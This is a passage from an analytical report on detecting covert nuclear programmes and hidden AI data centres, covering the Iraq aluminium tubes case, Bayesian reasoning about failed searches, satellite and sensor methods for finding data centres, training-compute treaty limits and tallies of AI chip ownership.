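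Much of the disagreement between Montgomery and Bollfrass probably comes from what they counted. Montgomery gave one verdict per country and chose only countries under suspicion, which are the hard cases. Bollfrass counted estimates, and a high share of correct estimates is easier to reach when few countries have a weapons programme. If 10 of 190 countries have one, someone who says "no programme" every time is right about 95 per cent of the time but misses all 10. A government worried about one closed state should give Montgomery's hard cases more weight than the overall average.

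Bollfrass also found that estimates were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, even though inspectors saw only declared sites. Estimates were worse for large, complex programmes and for those that relied on imports. The finding about imports seems to conflict with the idea that purchases reveal a programme, but it fits the case of Libya, where analysts knew what the programme was buying but misjudged what it was doing with the purchases.

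### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They wrote it in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted on war. Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade.

Inspectors had been out of Iraq for nearly four years, so intelligence agencies had little fresh evidence. The most important item was an Iraqi order for 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium, part of which they had intercepted in Jordan in 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The alloy was strong enough for rotors, and CIA analysts argued that Iraq would not pay for such precise tubes to make simple artillery rockets. Iraq had been secretive about the order, but UN sanctions barred it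 from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it had reason to hide the order even if the tubes were for rockets.

The government's best centrifuge experts, who worked for the Department of Energy, disagreed that the tubes were for centrifuges. The tube walls were about three times too thick for a good rotor, and the tubes matched the ones Iraq had used since the 1980s for an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau also favoured rockets and saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear programme. Administration officials played down these dissents, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes, but it wrongly accepted on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its programme.

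Inspectors returned in late November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites had found no sign of a revived programme and no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began 13 days later. American-led teams then searched Iraq for more than a year and concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

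The inquiries that followed agreed about the tubes. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the information available at the time had already indicated they were meant for rockets. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which also reviewed the Libya estimates, told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its report (WMD Commission, 2005) blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* noted that the commission thought American knowledge of Iran and North Korea was not much better.

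The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under political pressure, but it had no mandate to examine how the White House used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this limit left out a possible cause of the failure. If the White House had pushed the analysts too hard, the commission's advice to push them harder could make the problem worse.

In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found in July 2004 that the government's September 2002 public dossier on Iraq's weapons had relied on the intelligence more than its quality justified. British analysts had been cautious about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but the dossier omitted that Iraq would have had to re-engineer them substantially for use in centrifuges. Butler attributed part of the error to analysts overcorrecting after they had underestimated Iraq before 1991. He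 was also surprised that nobody had re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, when inspectors kept finding nothing.

Iraq was an extreme case, but American analysts had raised nuclear false alarms before. In 1998 they suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was for a nuclear facility. An American team went there in May 1999 and found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. Analysts had also been suspicious of another North Korean site, Hagap, since 1996. They variously took it for a reprocessing plant, an explosives test site and an underground reactor, and one specialist later suggested that it was the ruling party's archive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). Without a visit to Hagap, they could not settle the question as the American team had at Kumchang-ri.

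### Plants the size of a canteen

The tubes worried Washington because a real centrifuge plant would have been very hard to detect. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuges in 20 countries, along with once-secret American and British studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

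Thirteen of the 20 had built their plants without outside help, according to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 that built theirs with minimal resources. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to make material for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. A few dozen technicians could build it. The American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres.

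A 2008 Physics Today article by Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp reported that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, too little for an infrared camera to pick out. Older enrichment plants, which used huge compressors to push uranium gas through porous barriers, needed about 10,000. The traces of uranium that escape from a centrifuge plant are too faint to detect more than a few kilometres away.

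Kemp's sample shows how many countries could build centrifuges, not how many could hide them. It includes Italy and Sweden, neither of which built a bomb. He also cannot count any secret plants that were never detected. Intelligence agencies found the centrifuge projects in Libya and at Natanz partly by tracing purchases abroad, and a state that made its own centrifuges would leave far fewer purchases to trace. It would still need to run a competent research programme, which Kemp thinks was beyond Libya and possibly Iraq.

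### What silence is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a covert nuclear programme, and they run a search that catches 80 per cent of real programmes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent states. American forecasters achieved similar detection and false-alarm rates in 1960–66, although they were forecasting intentions, mostly in open countries.

Among 1,000 states like this one, 100 would have a programme, and the search would detect 80 of them. It would also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 states without one. Of these 170 alarms, 80 would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a programme from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. The search would find nothing in the remaining 830 states, but 20 of those would have a programme, so finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2.4 per cent.

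If the search catches only 30 per cent of real programmes, it misses 70 and finds nothing in 880 states altogether. Silence then lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to about 8. The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate).

If the strong search finds nothing, the odds that a state has a programme are multiplied by 0.22. If the weak search finds nothing, they are multiplied by 0.78. For a search that flagged states with and without programmes equally often, the multiplier would be 1, so finding nothing would leave the odds unchanged. Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have detected a real programme.

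Repeating a weak search helps less when each round can fail for the same reason. Five rounds of the 30 per cent search would lower the probability to about 3 per cent if each round had an independent chance of success. But a satellite that cannot see through a roof on its first pass will have the same problem on later passes.

The hunt for North Korea's centrifuges is a good example of a weak search that found nothing. According to Arms Control Wonk, American agencies suspected an enrichment plant, failed to find one and eventually decided that there might not be one. The plant that Hecker saw in 2010 suggested that they had been wrong.

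The search in Iraq was strong, but governments gave too little weight to the fact that it found nothing. Suppose an official in late 2002 was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the inspections were as good as the 80 per cent search. Finding nothing should have cut that confidence to 67 per cent, and a second, independent search of the same quality that also found nothing should have cut it to 31 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the confidence of an official who started at 99 per cent would have fallen much less. But the inspections should still have lowered confidence, which is one reason why Butler's complaint about the lack of any re-examination matters more than the original mistake over the tubes.

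### Simulating a race between hiding and finding

Past detection rates may not last if hiding becomes easier. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulated ten years of competition between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others notice. They gave each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and improves in steps, because governments tend to upgrade their sensors after a crisis. If *x* is the concealment score minus the detection score, the chance of catching a secret programme is

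0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4*x*)).

Even a badly outmatched detector therefore has a 10 per cent chance of finding a programme. Allison and Herzog assumed that some state starts a secret programme about once in 20 years. They modelled concealment improving at three speeds, with either two modest upgrades to detection or three large ones, starting in the first year. In some runs, attempts also became up to four times as frequent once concealment was far ahead of detection. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

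| Early doubling time of concealment technology | Modest upgrades | Large early upgrades | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detectors nearly eliminate the risk if concealment technology improves slowly, but barely change it if that technology improves quickly, unless there are also many more attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb. Kemp's work on centrifuges had also led him to focus on motives.

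Allison and Herzog acknowledge that their simulation is a way of thinking through assumptions, and some of those assumptions favour detection. They chose the 0.4 in the formula to match the IAEA's goal of a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. That goal is for inspections, mainly of declared material, and nobody has measured such a rate for hidden plants. The simulation also starts with detection 30 points ahead, which gives a chance of more than 99.99 per cent. The chance falls to 90 per cent only when the lead has shrunk to about five points. In practice, analysts took about six years to identify Syria's reactor at al-Kibar.

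The assumed rate of attempts has a similar problem, because the evidence for it includes only programmes that were discovered. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes uncovered since 1991 and drop the two that began before then, which leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. If outsiders found only half of the programmes, the true rate of attempts would be twice as high, and the simulation is about the half they missed.

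The formula also does not support their policy claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In their equations, the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so it would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 of its maximum, a reduction of about 6 per cent.

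## Finding hidden AI data centres from outside

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one is much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia launched in 2022, draw about 10 megawatts, including the servers around them. That is more than 50 times what the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon needed. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would give off as much heat as a reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year. But a hundred H100s draw only about 100 kilowatts, less than the Yongbyon centrifuges did, so the chance of finding a hidden AI project depends heavily on its size.

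### What gives a data centre away

The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The building needs so much cooling that the cooling equipment extends outside, usually as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a line along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. American substations are usually open yards of metal frames, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out of it.

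A warehouse can be as large as an AI data centre, but it has lorries and loading areas around its edges, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to identify most of a data centre's equipment. To count the small fans on the building's chillers (refrigeration units), they need pixels that cover about 30 centimetres. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs.

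Satellite images are more useful for following a data centre's construction than its operation. In October 2024 the company Khazna announced a large data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and on 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and FAS judges that the frame was only nearing completion in late August. In this case the company had already announced the site's location. FAS thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or to following activity after construction ends, when the cars in the car park may be the only thing that changes.

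Infrared sensors measure heat directly, and Wasil and colleagues considered them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and the cooling never stop. They think governments could use both visual and infrared satellites for this within a year, but doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

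Electricity records can also help find data centres. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A steady 10-megawatt load therefore narrows the search but doesn't show that a site runs AI, and analysts can see the load only if the electricity company shares its records or somebody steals them.

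A data centre that generates its own power stays out of those records, but satellites can photograph its power station. In April 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, although the company had permits for only 15. A closed state could keep such flights out of its airspace, but FAS notes that analysts could also have counted the turbines from orbit.

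Eavesdropping on a data centre's network connection is of limited use. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data in a distinctive pattern, but over cables inside the building. The traffic that leaves the site is modest and irregular. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of fans and compressors, but somebody has to place them near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

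### Clymer's classifier

The 10-megawatt threshold that recurs in this research comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Clymer's notes describe one of the smallest as a small university cluster.

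Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites it covers. If there were ten, a program that catches only 74 per cent of large data centres would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. They do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre either, which matters just as much in a search. If it did so once in every 1,000 buildings, analysts who ran it over a million large buildings would have 1,000 false leads to check.

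False alarms are hard to measure because nobody has a reliable list of data centres without AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model that ranks known data centres by how closely their infrastructure resembles that of confirmed AI sites. The researchers could not treat the remaining data centres as confirmed non-AI sites, since one with no published evidence of AI might still run it. They present the model as a screen that raises the proportion of AI sites among those it selects, not as a test of whether a particular site runs AI.

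### Mapping the largest sites

Epoch AI goes beyond classifying images and estimates how much computing power individual sites hold. Its public database began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent chance that the true share lay between 30 and 79 per cent. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had put the coverage at 15 per cent, but they counted chips rather than computing capacity, and one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

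The researchers usually start by collecting names and rough locations from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then look for the sites in satellite images. For instance, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and found some large new buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Permits often give the number and size of the backup generators.

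To estimate a site's power, the researchers count and measure its cooling equipment. They have specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which relate the number and diameter of the fans to the heat a unit can remove. They then calculate

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model put the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a permit for the building implies about 212.

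Most estimates are less exact than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. This comparison favours the model because the researchers had used some of the same figures to adjust it. They think about 80 per cent of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The method does not work on a standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon did not choose this design to fool satellites, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips get hotter.

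### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a data centre campus that Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. No foreign inspector has a right to enter the campus, so the study shows how much outsiders can measure without going inside, and it explains the methods used.

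The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone had few cooling towers, so its buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured ghosts around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite records the different colours. The fourth building showed no such signs, and the researchers expected it to start up in December.

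Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, but not how much of the space inside is in use. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, therefore multiplies the capacity by about 76 per cent, which gives 170 megawatts for the three running buildings. The 76 per cent is the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger area, a figure that satellites could not provide.

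The researchers could not see the chips either, so they inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The upper figure is almost four times the lower one, even though the researchers could photograph the site at any time.

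Nobody had hidden the campus, either. Land clearing began after an official ceremony in October 2023, Huawei's own documents indicate that the site uses servers for large AI models, and a local government announced the completion filing for the fourth building in September 2026. If the project had been secret, analysts could still have seen villages disappear and cooling towers go up, but they would have had much less reason to say that the buildings were for AI.

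The images do show that the first building at Horinger was running by June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began. That would be ample warning to investigate if somebody had noticed the site and wondered what it was. At al-Kibar, analysts had an image of the building for about two years before they knew it was a reactor.

Horinger is also one site among many. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It reports that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. If outsiders disagree that much about advertised data centres, they are unlikely to notice that a hidden one is missing from the total.

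Floor area does not help much in sorting them. For *GT Economic Investigates*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) visited a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips in Zhengzhou whose main hall covers only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten allow the same area for 10,000 H100s. Each Chinese chip may be weaker, but an analyst who looked only for enormous buildings would overlook the hall. Cooling plant and power supply would be better clues.

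### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a cluster could get before each detection method stopped working. The table summarises their conclusions.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | No deliberate concealment | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
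| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive | Nothing distinctive |

A cluster of 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for its building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 2,000-square-metre building with a row of tall towers on the ground beside it is therefore unusual. But a million smaller buildings would still include 30,000 with some kind of cooling tower, so analysts would have to recognise the unusual towers by their size and layout.

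A site with 1,000 chips has no cooling towers, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Its visible cooling equipment is a few long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, much like those on a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Their air-conditioning units are of a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw a similar amount of power.

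There are also more candidate sites to check when the clusters are smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Intelligence analysts could plausibly examine every site above 10 megawatts, but hardly every site above 0.1 megawatts.

The round numbers make these conclusions look more certain than they are. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, by Clymer. That research shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that deliberate concealment needs more research and leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Nobody has tested this by hiding a data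 centre and asking a separate team to find it.

The type of chip also affects how much computing a site can do with a given amount of power. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so a similar 10-megawatt site would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s for less than twice the power, so the same 10 megawatts would support more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state that had to rely on Huawei's current chips would therefore be easier to catch than one with a supply of new American chips.

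### Underground and underwater

A data centre inside a mountain has no visible roof or walls, but it still has to get rid of heat and bring in power. Satellites can also detect the digging, as they did at Fordow, but a tunnel for computers would look much the same as one for centrifuges.

Scher and Thiergart point out that intelligence services already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction, and they suggest using the same methods to find data centres. Seismic sensors can detect machinery hidden from cameras. But placing the sensors is again a problem, because a closed state controls the ground around the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small an underground cluster the sensors could detect.

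*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed steel capsules. Microsoft's largest fully submerged module, tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 megawatts and contained no AI training chips. The company formally ended the project in 2024.

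An underwater data centre would be easy to cool, and existing cables could carry the power. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A technician on land can often fix such a fault by replugging or cleaning a connector, but operators of a data centre on the seabed would have to raise the capsule or install a lot of spare equipment.

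Once such a cluster was running, satellites would seldom detect it. Neither ordinary cameras nor radar can see 35 metres down. Heat would show only in shallow or very calm water. For a lake, Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by dividing the heat released by the amount of water that carries it away:

A data centre that releases 150 megawatts of heat into water flowing at 0.005 metres a second through a cross-section of 300 metres by 35 metres would warm the water by about 0.7 °C, if the heat spread evenly. This assumes that warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes 4.18 million joules.

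The last three numbers are the speed of the water, the width of the cluster and the depth over which the heat mixes. The warming could reach 2.4 °C in summer, when only the upper layer mixes. Natural variation in the calmer ocean basins is about 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so a satellite might detect the lake. On most open coasts, currents would disperse the heat too quickly.

Underwater microphones would do slightly better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the mains supply, and a sensor might detect a cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But a state's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from its coast, so someone would usually have to place the sensor there without permission. Ships, wind farms and offshore platforms also produce sound in the same band, and the hum alone would be weak evidence of a cluster.

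Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting an underwater cluster while it was being built or repaired. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle heavy power cables. Satellites can follow these ships even when they switch off their tracking transponders, and can also watch the few shipyards able to make large pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is less likely to build underwater than underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can get to the machines and deliveries attract no attention. They consider a disguised building the easiest option, but it is also the one satellite analysts have studied least.

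### How much a small site can compute

Whether a missed site matters depends on what it can do. Several proposed treaties would limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, 10,000 H100s would therefore perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

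The next table uses the same assumptions to show how long a cluster would take to reach the training limits in proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Another proposal sets the limit at 10^25, and two others at 10^27.

| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
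| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites may well miss, would exceed the strictest limit in about 29 days. Even the hundred chips in a shipping container would do so within a year. These times could be roughly half as long, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Scher and colleagues would also put clusters of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen chips draw about 16 kilowatts, so satellites won't find them.

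Satellites would be much better at detecting violations of a limit of 10^27 operations. A single site below 10,000 H100s would need more than eight years to reach that limit, or about four with 8-bit numbers. A state that wanted to reach it sooner would have to build a site large enough to see, or coordinate many small sites, each of which could be exposed. On these assumptions, even the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger would need almost a year.

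But the higher limit may not stay safe. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, so a limit that blocks dangerous models today could let them through later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to lower their limits over time for this reason. Better chips also fit the same computing power into smaller buildings, and both trends make it easier for a state to hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips from the factory onwards to hold up better than detection as limits fall, because most of the world's supply passes through a handful of companies. Tracking would not help with the existing chips whose owners nobody can identify, and they want research on detection to continue as well.

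### A building and its power

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, even after a thorough analysis, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies and often keep the arrangements secret. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many customers. An analyst would need evidence from inside, such as an informant or an intercepted message, to know whether one of them was running a dangerous system.

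Satellites can record construction, cooling and sometimes signs that the machines are switched on. Epoch AI could tell that a building at Horinger was in use because its fans were moving. But moving fans don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, running cyberattacks or translating emails.

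## Counting AI chips instead of uranium

Outsiders who can't find a hidden data centre may still be able to count the chips that went into it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, tracking chips would probably be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can share one training run over a network. The IAEA has done this kind of counting with uranium and plutonium for decades, and its counts are never exact, even when it has full access to a plant.

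### The error in a plutonium balance

At a real plant, the inspectors' figure for material unaccounted for is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, some of it ends up in waste, and every scale and chemical analysis is slightly off. Inspectors therefore have to decide how big a shortfall must be before they suspect theft.

They compare it with a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects the balance of a reprocessing plant to be off by about 1 per cent, and

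8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

which is ten significant quantities.

Suppose the 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, so that the balance at a plant where nothing was taken lands within 80 kilograms of zero about two years in three. If inspectors will accept one false alarm in 20 years, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kilograms seem to be missing. An operator who took 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an operator who took nothing. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator only if the operator took about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

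More frequent balances help because the plant handles about 670 kilograms a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than one significant quantity. But if the same badly calibrated instrument causes the error every month, the errors still add up to 80 kilograms over the year. This is one reason the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras.

Reactor fuel is easy to account for because it comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its AI chips just as exactly, but a closed state does not give them that access.

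### Who owns 20 million H100-equivalents

Outsiders can instead start by inspecting the factories where AI chips are made. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty could put inspectors in all of these companies' plants.

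Without such a treaty, the best public tally relies on financial data. Epoch AI uses each chipmaker's reported revenue, typical prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips the company has sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia, for instance, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI checks those estimates against the customers' reported spending.

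Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this tally that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and its figures for the main owners add up to the same totals.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
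|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases only | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

The difference matters because the 4.5 million in the last two rows could be fewer than two million of Nvidia's newer B200s.

The tally is much less precise than a plutonium balance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is wider than the whole official Chinese stock, even though Google is a listed company with no particular reason to hide its chips. Epoch AI has most confidence in its estimates for Nvidia's chips and least in those for Amazon's. Chips also take time to go into use after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps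 16 million were running. The other 4 million were in warehouses, in transit or waiting for a data centre, where missing chips would be easy to overlook.

### The size of the remainder

Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists small cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that want their own machines, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still have no known owner after further tracing, and they use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

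That is a very loose bound. A million H100-equivalents could carry out 10^27 operations, the highest limit in the treaty proposals, in about 29 days. At a single site they would draw about a gigawatt, and the site would be hard to miss in satellite images. But the same chips could be split among a thousand sites of a thousand chips each, and analysts cannot reliably recognise sites that small. A small closed state with no chip industry might want only one such site, and its thousand chips would be 0.03 per cent of the total in the "everyone else" row.

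The bound is also out of date. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the world's stock has probably more than doubled since the tally.

A newer Epoch AI tally uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. By October 2026 it put 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. It adds that China holds 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, which means the average chip there has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

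The 10 per cent is not comparable with the ownership tally's figure of about 5 per cent for China, because the tally covers an earlier period and leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large part of the Chinese total.

### Fifty thousand missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the rules for much of that time. This smuggling is the best available test of how well outsiders can account for chips that someone wants to hide.

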